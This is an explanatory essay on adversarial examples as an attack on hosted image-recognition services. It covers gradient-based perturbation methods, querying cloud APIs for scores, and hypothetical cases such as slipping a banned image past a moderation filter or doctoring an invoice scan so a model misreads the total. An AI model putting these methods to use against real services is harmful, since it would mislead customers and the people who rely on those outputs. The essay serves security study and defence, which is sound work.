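# Adversarial examples as a security risk for machine-learning services hosted by third parties

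## What an adversarial example is and what a hosted model reveals

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, but a person would still judge it the same way. The alteration is often too small to see. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) includes two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels the first as a stop sign and the second as a yield sign.

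The condition about the human observer excludes changes that would also mislead a person. Painting over a stop sign can make a model misread it, but a driver would misread it too, so the error would not usually be considered a fault in the model. Some definitions leave this condition out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, counts any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. It lists cases in images, sound, video, text and computer programs.

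Many organisations use such models without running them. A provider hosts the model, and a customer sends it photographs or recordings over the internet and builds a product on the answers. Here, an attacker is a person who submits altered inputs to the hosted model, either directly or through the customer's product. If the attacker succeeds, the service has lost output integrity, the property that an output reflects the intended judgement of the input and that no attacker has steered it. The risk to the provider or customer depends a good deal on what the attacker can learn about the hosted model.

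### A classifier, its gradient and a perturbation

A classifier is a function. It takes an input $x$, which for an image is the list of all its pixel values, and returns a list of probabilities, one for each class:

$$F(x) = (F_1(x), F_2(x), \dots, F_N(x))$$

A model that reads handwritten digits has $N = 10$. The label is the class with the largest probability, $\ell(x) = \arg\max_j F_j(x)$.

In a neural network, $F$ is a chain of simpler functions called layers, each with adjustable numbers called weights, written together as $\theta$. To train the network, a developer feeds it many inputs $x$ with known correct labels $y$ and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss guides the adjustment. It lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes.

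An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which has one entry per pixel value. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that value slightly would raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can also compute this one with little computation.

The perturbation, $z$, is the change the attacker adds to the input, and a norm measures its size. The max norm, $\|z\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any one pixel value. The Euclidean norm, $\|z\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation that is smaller by one norm can be larger by the other. For example, a colour image 224 pixels on a side has about 150,000 pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 0.007 gives a max norm of 0.007 and a Euclidean norm of about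 2.7, and hardly anyone would notice. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both norms. So a norm is only a convenient stand-in for what people notice.

The basic problem is then to find a small $z$ such that the model's label for $x + z$ differs from its label for $x$:

$$\min_z \|z\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(x+z) \neq \ell(x)$$

where $x + z$ must still be a valid image. This is an untargeted attack, which is content with any wrong output. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong output $t$, so its condition is $\ell(x+z) = t$. Every successful targeted attack also solves the untargeted problem, but the reverse does not hold, and the targeted version generally needs a larger perturbation or more work. Which one an attacker needs depends on the purpose. Getting a photograph of a weapon past a filter requires only that the model call it something harmless, whereas passing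 as a particular employee at a face-recognition gate requires one specific label. In a filter with just two classes the distinction disappears.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They measured perturbations by the Euclidean norm and solved the targeted problem approximately, using an optimiser that balanced the perturbation's size against the loss for the chosen label. For every network and sample they studied, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original by eye, whereas random noise of similar size rarely changed the label. Every photograph in one altered set was classified as "ostrich", and the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065. Vassilev and colleagues recount that researchers had already fooled linear spam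 filters with altered messages in 2004, and that a second group independently arrived at a similar gradient method in 2013.

### Computing an adversarial example

The optimiser in the 2013 work was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$z = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

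The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label. The max norm of the perturbation is then $\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, gave a photograph. That is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, measured on the scale to which GoogLeNet converts pixel values.

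Goodfellow and his co-authors also proposed a reason why such small changes suffice. Suppose part of the model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the shift per pixel stays tiny. With the illustrative values $\varepsilon = 0.007$, $m = 0.01$ and $n = 150{,}000$, the sum moves by 10.5, which is a large change because a classifier uses an exponential to turn this quantity into a probability.

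It is less certain that this linear account explains real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along the line from an input to its gradient-sign counterpart. The line crossed many boundaries between regions where the network is exactly linear, more than a line in a random direction did. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear account. That may be slightly too strong, since a function can pass through many linear pieces while its slope changes little overall. The gradient-sign method works either way, because it needs only a gradient that gives a direction in which the loss increases.

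The method works, at least on undefended models. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of adversarial examples that fool the target. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.25 and raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9 percent and that of a stronger network to 89.4 percent. The stronger network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 percent. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15 percent. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger $\varepsilon$ fools the model more often but makes the change easier for a person to see. A success rate therefore means little without the size of the perturbation.

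A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{s+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{s} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{s}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{s}$ is the altered image after $s$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the attacker allows, such as those with max norm at most $\varepsilon$. Whenever a step leaves the set, the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest allowed image. For the max norm, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. One step from $x$ with $\alpha = \varepsilon$ gives the fast gradient sign method. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label $t$ and steps in the opposite direction to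 lower the loss for $t$.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters in projected gradient descent. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with none much higher than the rest. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They could not exclude a rare, stronger perturbation that the search had missed, and their evidence came only from the networks they tried. Still, this result is why researchers commonly use projected gradient descent as the standard test of a model's resistance.

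### What the attacker knows

Both formulas contain $\theta$, so an attacker can evaluate them only with the model's weights, or at least with a copy of the model that will compute gradients on request. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is a white-box attack. Few attackers of a commercial service have that knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues say that the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box cases fall between the two, such as when an attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

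A hosted model appears to be a black box because no one outside the provider, including the customer, receives its weights. An attacker may still compute the perturbation on a substitute model held locally, or work from the hosted model's answers. Knowing what goes into the service and what comes out helps with either method.

### From request to answer

A request to an image service is short. Google's service takes the image, the type of task (such as finding labels or reading text), the maximum number of results, and optionally one of two built-in model versions, "stable" or "latest". Rekognition, the image service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, takes an image or a pointer to a stored one, and lets the caller set the maximum number of labels and the minimum confidence a label needs to be returned.

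Before running the model, the service converts the uploaded file into the array of numbers that the model takes as input, typically by decompressing the file, resizing the picture to a fixed shape and rescaling the pixel values. A speech service processes recordings in a comparable way. The caller normally cannot see these steps, and they complicate an attack. If $T$ stands for the preprocessing, the hosted service computes $F(T(x+z))$, so $T$ may remove part of a $z$ designed for $F$ alone. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, and saving the image in 8-bit form rounds off changes finer than the format can hold. These steps are not designed as a defence. An attacker who can guess $T$ can include it when calculating $z$, and one who works only from the service's answers is already attacking the preprocessing and the model together.

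After the model has run, the service trims and formats the result and sends it back.

### Ready-made and customer-trained models

Providers sell two kinds of hosted model. One is a ready-made model, such as Rekognition's general label detection, which the provider trains once and offers to every customer. The other is a custom model, which the provider trains on a customer's own labelled data and which serves only that customer. AWS has a separate call for custom models, and the caller must name the trained model version to use, according to the copy of the AWS instructions in Quantargo's *rekognition detect custom labels*.

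An attacker who wants to fool a product built on a ready-made model can open an account with the same provider and practise on the same model without the customer seeing it. Querying a customer-trained model directly requires permission from the customer's account, so an outsider has to go through the customer's product. But a customer may train on a small and narrow set of data, and the provider's experience with its general model is of little use in predicting how well such a model will resist attack.

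The well-known attack by Papernot and colleagues targeted models that MetaMind, Amazon and Google hosted and had trained automatically for the researchers' own account. The researchers did not know which model each provider had chosen or what its weights were, so this was a fair test of black-box access. But they did not attack a ready-made service that other people relied on.

### What different answers give away

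The least informative answer a hosted model can return is a label alone. A label carries at most about 3.3 bits of information with ten classes, and just under 10 bits with a thousand. In practice it carries far less, because nearly all small changes to an image leave the label unchanged. The attacker learns something only when the input crosses the boundary between two classes. Attacks that use only labels are called decision-based attacks.

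Scores are much more useful. For each label that it finds in an image, AWS returns a name and a level of confidence; a picture of a lighthouse by the sea yields separate labels for the lighthouse, the sea and the rock. Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* describes a similar answer with scores between 0 and 1. A score moves even when the label does not, so an attacker can tell whether a change was a step in the right direction. In principle the attacker can recover the missing gradient this way. Nudge pixel value $i$ by a small amount $h$, see how the score for class $j$ responds, and

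$$\frac{F_j(x + h e_i) - F_j(x)}{h}$$

approximates one entry of the gradient of that score, where $e_i$ is the image with a 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Done naively, this takes one query per pixel value and one more for the starting point. Attacks that use scores are score-based attacks.

Services usually return only the top few labels, which hides the scores of the rest, but the caller can change the limits. MetaCPAN's *Paws::Rekognition::DetectLabels*, which reproduces an older version of the AWS documentation, lists a default minimum confidence of 55 percent for returned labels. For customer-trained models, a caller who sets the minimum to 0 gets every label back.

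Some services return something between a label and a score. When Google Cloud checks an image for adult or violent content, it returns one of five levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google says it uses this scale to keep results stable when it upgrades the model, but the scale also hides small changes in the score from an attacker, who sees a change only when the score crosses into another level.

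A transcript of speech, or of text in a picture, gives the attacker more information than a single label does, because a partly successful attack changes some of the words. Without confidence scores, though, the attacker cannot see how close the next word is to changing. Google's text recognition returns a confidence score for each page, paragraph, word and character, which provides much of that missing information.

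Multimodal models accept images or audio along with written instructions and reply in free text. An attacker can learn a lot from these replies, because they can describe an image at length and the attacker chooses the question. Progress is hard to measure, however, because a reply may not contain any number that tracks the model's internal probabilities. The wording may also vary between identical requests, so a different answer does not always mean that the perturbation had an effect.

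The outputs described above go to the account holder, who may pass on much less. For example, a website that uses a hosted model to screen uploads might tell users only whether it accepted a picture. An attacker who can reach the model only through that website then learns one bit per attempt, whatever scores the provider returns to the website.

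## The case for treating misclassification as an attack on output integrity

All classifiers make mistakes, such as when a filter lets a prohibited picture through. But when someone has engineered the mistake, it can be seen as closer to tampering with a record than to a fault in a machine. The argument for this view begins with the vocabulary that security engineers use for any computer system.

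### The security triad

The three main terms in that vocabulary are confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the security triad. An outsider breaches the confidentiality of a company's payroll database by reading it, its integrity by changing a salary, and its availability by knocking it offline. Applying these terms to a classifier takes some thought, because the model produces a label anew for each input rather than storing it as a record that someone can overwrite.

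Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, worked out an early version of this argument for intrusion detection systems, which label each event on a computer network as normal or as an intrusion. In an integrity attack, the attacker gets the system to label intrusions as normal. In an availability attack, the attacker causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes effectively unusable and its administrators may switch it off. They also distinguished attacks that interfere with training from exploratory attacks, which only probe a finished model. In these terms, an adversarial example that gets malware past a hosted scanner is an exploratory integrity attack.

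Barreno and colleagues reserved "attack" for actions against the learning system and "intrusion" for actions against the computers behind it. Under these definitions, an attacker who fools the detector has attacked it successfully, even if the intrusion that follows fails.

Their definition of integrity suits filters and detectors, where the main worry is letting something bad through, but it does not fit a single false alarm well. A Microsoft guide to ranking machine-learning vulnerabilities (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) includes an attacker who gets harmless emails classified as spam. Nothing bad gets through and the filter still works, but the attacker has deliberately made someone miss a message.

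Papernot and colleagues use a broader definition. They call the hosted model an "oracle", a term from cryptography for a system that answers questions without revealing its workings. Their attacker has the untargeted goal, $\ell(x+z) \neq \ell(x)$, so any change of label counts, in either direction and among any number of classes. They write that this goal "corresponds to an attack on the oracle's output integrity".

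The formula compares the model's output with its earlier output, not with the correct label. If the model had mislabelled the original photograph, a perturbation that corrected the label would also satisfy the formula. Papernot and colleagues avoid this problem in their written description, where the attacker seeks a class other than the correct one.

The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, defines an integrity violation more fully, as deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce the predictions the attacker wants. Performance is judged against the system's purpose, so the email in the spam folder counts and the accidental correction does not. Ordinary inaccuracy doesn't count either, because nobody interfered. Vassilev and colleagues classify adversarial examples as integrity violations. They reserve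 availability for attacks that keep other users from timely and reliable access, such as inputs designed to make a model waste energy and time. Their third category, privacy compromise, covers leaks of training data or of the model itself, and replaces confidentiality in the triad.

### If nobody broke in

Calling this an attack on integrity raises an obvious difficulty. The attacker had permission to submit a picture, either as an account holder or as an ordinary visitor to a website. The query did not change the weights $\theta$, and the model computed $F(x+z)$ exactly as it would have for anyone else.

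*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, defines integrity as the assurance that only authorised parties can modify the machine-learning system. It lists perturbation attacks as integrity violations, but also records that they do not violate the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. Taken literally, its definition of integrity does not cover perturbation attacks, because the attacker modifies a picture, not the system.

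One solution is to locate the damage in the input, as Marshall and colleagues do when they call a perturbation "a breach of model input integrity", while conceding that the result is not necessarily an access violation. *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), a post on the security-design blog Shostack + Friends, goes further and disputes the claim that there is no access violation. In its example, an attacker alters an X-ray so that a model changes its classification from normal to abnormal. The attacker needs special privileges to put the altered file back into the hospital's image store, and altering the file is already tampering. Whether anyone violated access controls therefore depends on where the attacker is in the system.

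That seems right for X-rays, but it applies only where somebody else made the original. A person who uploads his own picture to a public website has not corrupted anything that others entrusted to him. The altered picture does not depart from any authorised version.

An adversarial example deprives customers of the service they pay for, even though it leaves the model intact. Customers use a moderation service to find out whether pictures are obscene, and its answers are useful only if they depend on what the pictures show. An attacker who chooses an answer and then constructs an input to produce it has made the decision himself, but the customer receives it as though it were the model's classification.

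Security engineers already reason this way about conventional software. In SQL injection, a common attack on websites, the attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs them. The database, too, processes that text as it always does. Engineers still treat the result as a breach, because the site's owner meant the text to be a name and other people depend on the database handling it as one.

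The comparison with SQL injection is weak in one respect, because nobody can write down a complete rule for labelling pictures as a person would. A programmer can state the rule that SQL injection breaks, which is that text from the form must never run as a command, and can then enforce it. *Hacking AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that developers often cannot patch machine-learning vulnerabilities the way they patch traditional software. Without an exact rule, it can also be hard to tell that an attack has taken place. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined a deployed system with millions of users, and their paper *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* points out that a defender may not know whether a strange input is an attack or just something new. I think this is a serious problem for detection and repair. It is a weaker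 objection to calling misclassification an attack on output integrity, because an attack can take place even when the victim cannot distinguish it from an accident.

Some security teams no longer require a break-in for something to count as a security problem. Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its scheme for rating reported vulnerabilities. One of them, "inference manipulation", covers weaknesses that let someone manipulate the model's response to individual requests without modifying the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Warning Signs* (2019) had already described how people can use other methods to do what once required "hacking".

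### When a wrong label becomes a breach

If the reply rests on somebody's reliance on the output, it cannot apply to every wrong label that someone provokes. It needs an attacker who determined the judgement, another person who took it at face value, and some harm that followed. Spelled out, a wrong label is a security breach when:

1. the attacker controls the input, or enough of it to steer the output;
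2. someone else relies on the output as a judgement of that input;
3. the attacker gains or the other party loses;
4. no later check catches the error in time.

These conditions are narrower than the definitions above. Papernot and colleagues' formula includes neither reliance nor loss, and Vassilev and colleagues define the attack but decline to recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on the application. The conditions and the definitions are compatible, because a method can be an attack on output integrity in general even if a particular use of it harms nobody.

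Each condition is necessary. Without control over the input, for example, a wrong label is an accident, such as a model misreading a blurred photograph. Some inputs are easier to control than others. Evtimov and colleagues note that an attacker on a cloud service can set the pixels directly, whereas an attacker trying to fool a camera has to project fake objects or make physical ones, which takes far more effort. Inputs are easy to control on hosted models that accept uploaded files.

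A wrong label has no effect on anyone unless someone relies on it. How much they rely on it depends on the product, and the same label from the same model may sort holiday photographs for one customer and screen weapons listings for another. Microsoft similarly says in its guidance on assessing AI risks that severity depends on the use case, and that a critical system remains critical after machine learning is added to it.

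The condition requires either a gain or a loss because some attackers profit from an error and others only want to do damage. Marshall and colleagues describe a flood of false positives meant to overwhelm a monitoring team with fraudulent alerts. The sender may gain nothing from any single alert. When the attacker does want a profit, Evtimov and colleagues recommend weighing the gain against the resources the attack would consume, since few people will put much effort into an error that gains them little, such as getting a cat labelled as a dog.

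The later check is a matter of degree too. Let $s$ be the share of adversarial examples that fool the model, and $c$ the share of those that the check catches. The share that gets all the way through is

$$s(1-c)$$

With illustrative values of $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.95$, this is 4.5 percent. An attacker who can try 50 inputs, each with an independent 4.5 percent chance, will get at least one through with probability $1 - 0.955^{50}$, or about 90 percent. A good check therefore also needs a limit on repeated attempts. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try against deployed systems, even with full knowledge of them, and suggest that a system stop processing inputs and revealing its responses after several wrong ones.

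Google (2023) made a similar distinction when it set out which AI vulnerabilities it would pay outside researchers to report. Misclassification qualified if an adversary could reliably trigger it in a security control and abuse it for malicious use or gain, but not if there was no feasible path to harm. The phrase "security control" implies that someone relies on the output, and "reliably" excludes one-off errors, which the four conditions would include. Google later changed the programme's scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, so these criteria may not be its current rules.

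### Three cases

A researcher who fools a hosted model in his own account controls every input and gets the wrong labels he wanted. Nobody else relies on those labels, so nobody loses anything. Papernot and colleagues were in this position, since they attacked only models trained for their own account. They told the providers about the attacks and noted that they had caused no damage. By their formula, they had attacked the output integrity of three services, but by the four conditions they had found a vulnerability without breaching anything.

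However, a provider may offer the same ready-made model to all its customers. If the researcher had fooled such a model, his input might also work against other customers. Having that input still wouldn't be a breach, but anyone who obtained it could commit one with little further effort.

A user might upload a prohibited image to a website that relies on a hosted moderation service, such as Google's check for adult or violent content. The user controls the file, and the site acts on the service's label, so if the service mislabels the image, the user can show people something the site had decided to block. The image is only worth posting if people can still recognise it, so it also meets the human part of the definition of an adversarial example. This is the integrity attack that Barreno and colleagues described, with the moderation filter in place of the intrusion detector.

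Whether the misclassification amounts to a breach depends on what happens next. If a moderator looks at every upload before publication, the false label does no harm. If visitors report the picture a day later, the site limits the damage but does not prevent it. The common-sense arrangement of having staff review only what the model flags gives no protection here, because the false label that gets the picture published also keeps it out of the reviewers' queue. The check has to be independent of the output it checks, since otherwise $c$ is zero for this kind of error.

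Evtimov and colleagues think that users are currently more likely to try much simpler manipulations, such as cropping a picture or drawing over part of it, than carefully computed perturbations. That affects how often computed perturbations occur, but the website ends up with a misclassified picture whichever method worked.

The third case is hypothetical, and more valuable to the attacker. A company receives scanned invoices from its suppliers, a hosted model reads them, and accounting software pays the totals. A supplier alters a scan so that a person reads 1,000 but the model reads 7,000. Because the company relies on the model's reading, it pays the larger amount. Unlike the attacker in the hospital X-ray case, the supplier doesn't need write access to a protected store, because it is the legitimate source of the document and so controls the input.

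Comparing the invoice with the original purchase order would catch this, provided the order comes from the company's own records. But if a second model is used to judge whether the invoice looks reasonable, and it works from the first model's transcript, its judgment will be based on the same error. Evtimov and colleagues found this pattern in the systems they examined. The vulnerabilities often came from the way program logic combined the outputs of several models, and one model's failure to stop a bad input exposed the models after it. Making each model more accurate did not by itself fix such errors.

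The supplier could have printed 7,000 on the invoice, and the model would have read it correctly, but that would be ordinary invoice fraud. Altering the scan instead makes the paper trail look honest. An auditor who pulls the file finds a correct invoice that the software misread, and may well blame a bad scan. If anyone notices the error, the supplier returns the payment and can try again.

### What third-party hosting adds

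All four conditions could hold for a model that a company runs on its own machines. Third-party hosting changes how easily an attacker can meet them and who can notice.

A provider's ready-made model serves many customers, and an input that fools it for one may fool it for all of them. Barreno and colleagues anticipated this in 2006, writing that someone with access to a public intrusion classifier can test an intrusion against it and be sure that every deployment of the same classifier will accept it. An ordinary account gives enough access to do this with a ready-made hosted model. If finding a working input takes effort $C$ and the input then succeeds against $n$ customers, the effort per victim is $C/n$, so an attack that would not be worth the effort against one small website may be worth it against a hundred.

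An adversarial input that works against one customer of a service may fail against another. Customers choose different confidence thresholds, and some resize or recompress files before sending them, which may spoil the perturbation. Customer-trained models also differ from one another, and a provider may replace a model after the attacker has practiced on it. Reuse also depends on the input. An attacker can send the same banned propaganda image to every site that uses the same filter, but a supplier who doctors an invoice for one company can reuse only the method on others.

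Sharing also benefits defenders. Barreno and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a classifier trained on many organisations' data learns to recognise new attacks sooner but is less secret. When a provider repairs a shared model, every customer gets the repair at once.

The customer cannot make this repair, since he can neither inspect the weights nor retrain a ready-made model on the inputs that fooled it. He is also limited in how he can test the model. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes tests that rotate, blur or darken an image, which anyone can run through the public interface, from tests that use the model's gradient to find the worst perturbation, which largely depend on having the model's parameters. For the second kind, the customer mostly has to trust the provider, and Goodman and colleagues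 warn that keeping models in the cloud can give a false sense of security. He can still change his own product so that it relies less on a single label or includes an independent check.

Finally, hosting divides the evidence of an attack between the provider and the customer. The provider sees the queries and the model's answers, but it does not know the correct answers and usually does not learn whether the picture went online or the invoice was paid. The customer sees the consequences, perhaps weeks later, but not the attacker's practice queries, which went through another account. In the invoice example, the provider has a log entry with a confident reading of 7,000 and the company has an overpayment, and neither looks much like an attack on its own.

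Reporting the problem may not reveal that it was an attack. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, a 2025 study of how companies handle such reports, includes adversarial examples among AI vulnerabilities. It notes that these vulnerabilities often sit outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. A company that reported the misread invoice to its provider would most likely describe it as a recognition error, and the provider would have little reason to treat it as anything else.

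## The case that this is first a reliability problem

A provider that logs the misread invoice as a recognition error may be partly right. Hosted models also misread unaltered invoices, especially when the scan is grainy or crooked. On the reliability view, an adversarial example is another symptom of a model that generalises poorly, which means it does well on inputs like those in its training data and badly on others. On this view, an attacker mostly exposes faults that would have affected honest users anyway, so the provider should put its effort into a better model.

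Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue for a similar view in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describing errors on adversarial images and errors on randomly corrupted images as "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". Their evidence about the cause is strong, but it is less clear that a provider can judge its exposure to attack from the errors its honest users encounter.

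### Three error rates

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word, "error", for three quantities. The first is the average error on ordinary inputs, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs $x$ and correct labels $y$ that the service normally receives:

$$R_{\text{ordinary}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(x)\neq y\big]$$

The average error under random corruption adds a change $r$, drawn from some distribution $Q$ such as camera noise, without regard to the model:

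$$R_{\text{random}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\; r\sim Q}\big[\ell(x+r)\neq y\big]$$

The worst-case error counts an input as a failure if any allowed perturbation at all would produce a wrong label:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(x+z)\neq y \ \text{ for some } z\in\mathcal{S}\big]$$

The same model's error under random corruption and its worst-case error can differ enormously. Suppose that for every picture, exactly one in a hundred small changes causes an error. If the corruption distribution $Q$ is uniform over those changes, the error under random corruption is 1 percent, but the worst-case error is 100 percent.

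The worst-case error is at least as high as the ordinary error, provided that the set of allowed perturbations $\mathcal{S}$ includes making no change. It can still be lower than the error under random corruption, because researchers usually test with noise far larger than the perturbations they allow an attacker. For example, heavy static may cause a model to misclassify a picture that it would classify correctly under any faint perturbation.

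### A chosen perturbation and a random one

The linear model from the first section shows how much the choice of perturbation matters. An attacker who matched the sign of each shift $\varepsilon$ to the sign of its weight moved the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the size of the weights.

If the signs are random instead, each contribution is $+\varepsilon m$ or $-\varepsilon m$ with equal probability, and most of them cancel. The total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The chosen perturbation is therefore more effective by a factor of

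$$\frac{\varepsilon m n}{\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}}=\sqrt{n}$$

For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, $n = 224\times224\times3 = 150{,}528$, and the factor is about 388. With the earlier illustrative values, $\varepsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.01$, the chosen perturbation moves the score by 10.5, while a random one typically moves it by 0.027. A perturbation with random signs would have to shift each value by about 2.7 to have the same effect, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

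Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested them on gradient-sign adversarial examples. Without any defence, the error rate was 89.4 percent. Training on images with random perturbations the same size as the adversarial ones left it at 86.2 percent for one type of noise and 90.4 percent for another, because the noise rarely shifted an image in a harmful direction. Training on adversarial examples themselves, known as adversarial training, reduced it to 17.9 percent.

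### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The arithmetic so far counts against the reliability view, because a model can withstand random noise and still fail against a chosen perturbation of the same size. Ford and colleagues use the same geometry to argue for the reliability view, starting from the case where a model does make some errors in large random noise.

Take a correctly labelled image and add Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, as in a linear model, only the movement towards the boundary matters, and that movement is itself a normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$. An error occurs when it exceeds $d$, the Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary. Hence

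$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1 percent, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. The noisy copies that reveal this error rate are typically at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For the small CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values, that distance is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. For an image with 150,528 values, the same error rate would make it about 167 times the distance to the nearest error.

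Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1 percent errors, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance they found was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, a classifier labeled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. However, an attack that accepted any wrong label found a different error at 0.024, so the distance predicted from the error rate for one wrong label can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

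A theorem about Gaussian distributions implies that a model that often errs on noisy copies of an image is also vulnerable to small perturbations of those copies. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the model errs on a share $\mu$ of the copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the bound holds whatever the shape of the model's decision boundary. The theorem covers only images that are already noisy, so it does not determine how far a clean image is from an error.

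The reliability view is convincing as an explanation of why adversarial examples exist, but less encouraging as a plan for removing them. In the linear case with $\sigma = 0.1$, cutting the error rate in noise from one in a hundred to one in a million increases the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to only 0.48. Honest users would notice a ten-thousandfold improvement, but an attacker would need a perturbation only about twice as large. Making the model tolerate twice as much noise at the original error rate would increase the distance by nearly as much.

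Ford and colleagues also found a failure that involved no attacker. A network trained to cope with noise labelled 57 percent of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise. It labelled only 10 percent correctly on the published copies of the same kind of noisy image, which had been JPEG-compressed, even though people can hardly see the difference. Customers of hosted services routinely compress images, and a provider that investigated only suspected attacks would miss such failures.

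### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a different account of the cause. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has done the most harm that $\mathcal{S}$ allows:

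$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{z\in\mathcal{S}}\, y f(x+z)\Big] > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and fragile. An example would be a faint texture that occurs more often in photographs of cats. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, even a fragile one.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist by slightly perturbing each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelling the image to match. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for example. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they had chosen the wrong labels at random, the network got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent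 after normal training and 10 percent by guessing.

Some correct visible information might have leaked into the randomly relabelled set, so the team also ran a version in which every image in a given class received the same wrong label. The visible content then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still got 43.7 percent right. The perturbations must therefore have carried patterns that help to classify unaltered photographs.

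A companion experiment used training images rebuilt to retain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was fairly resistant to attack. Together the experiments suggest that much of the vulnerability comes from the data. They also help explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, since separately trained models can learn the same fragile patterns.

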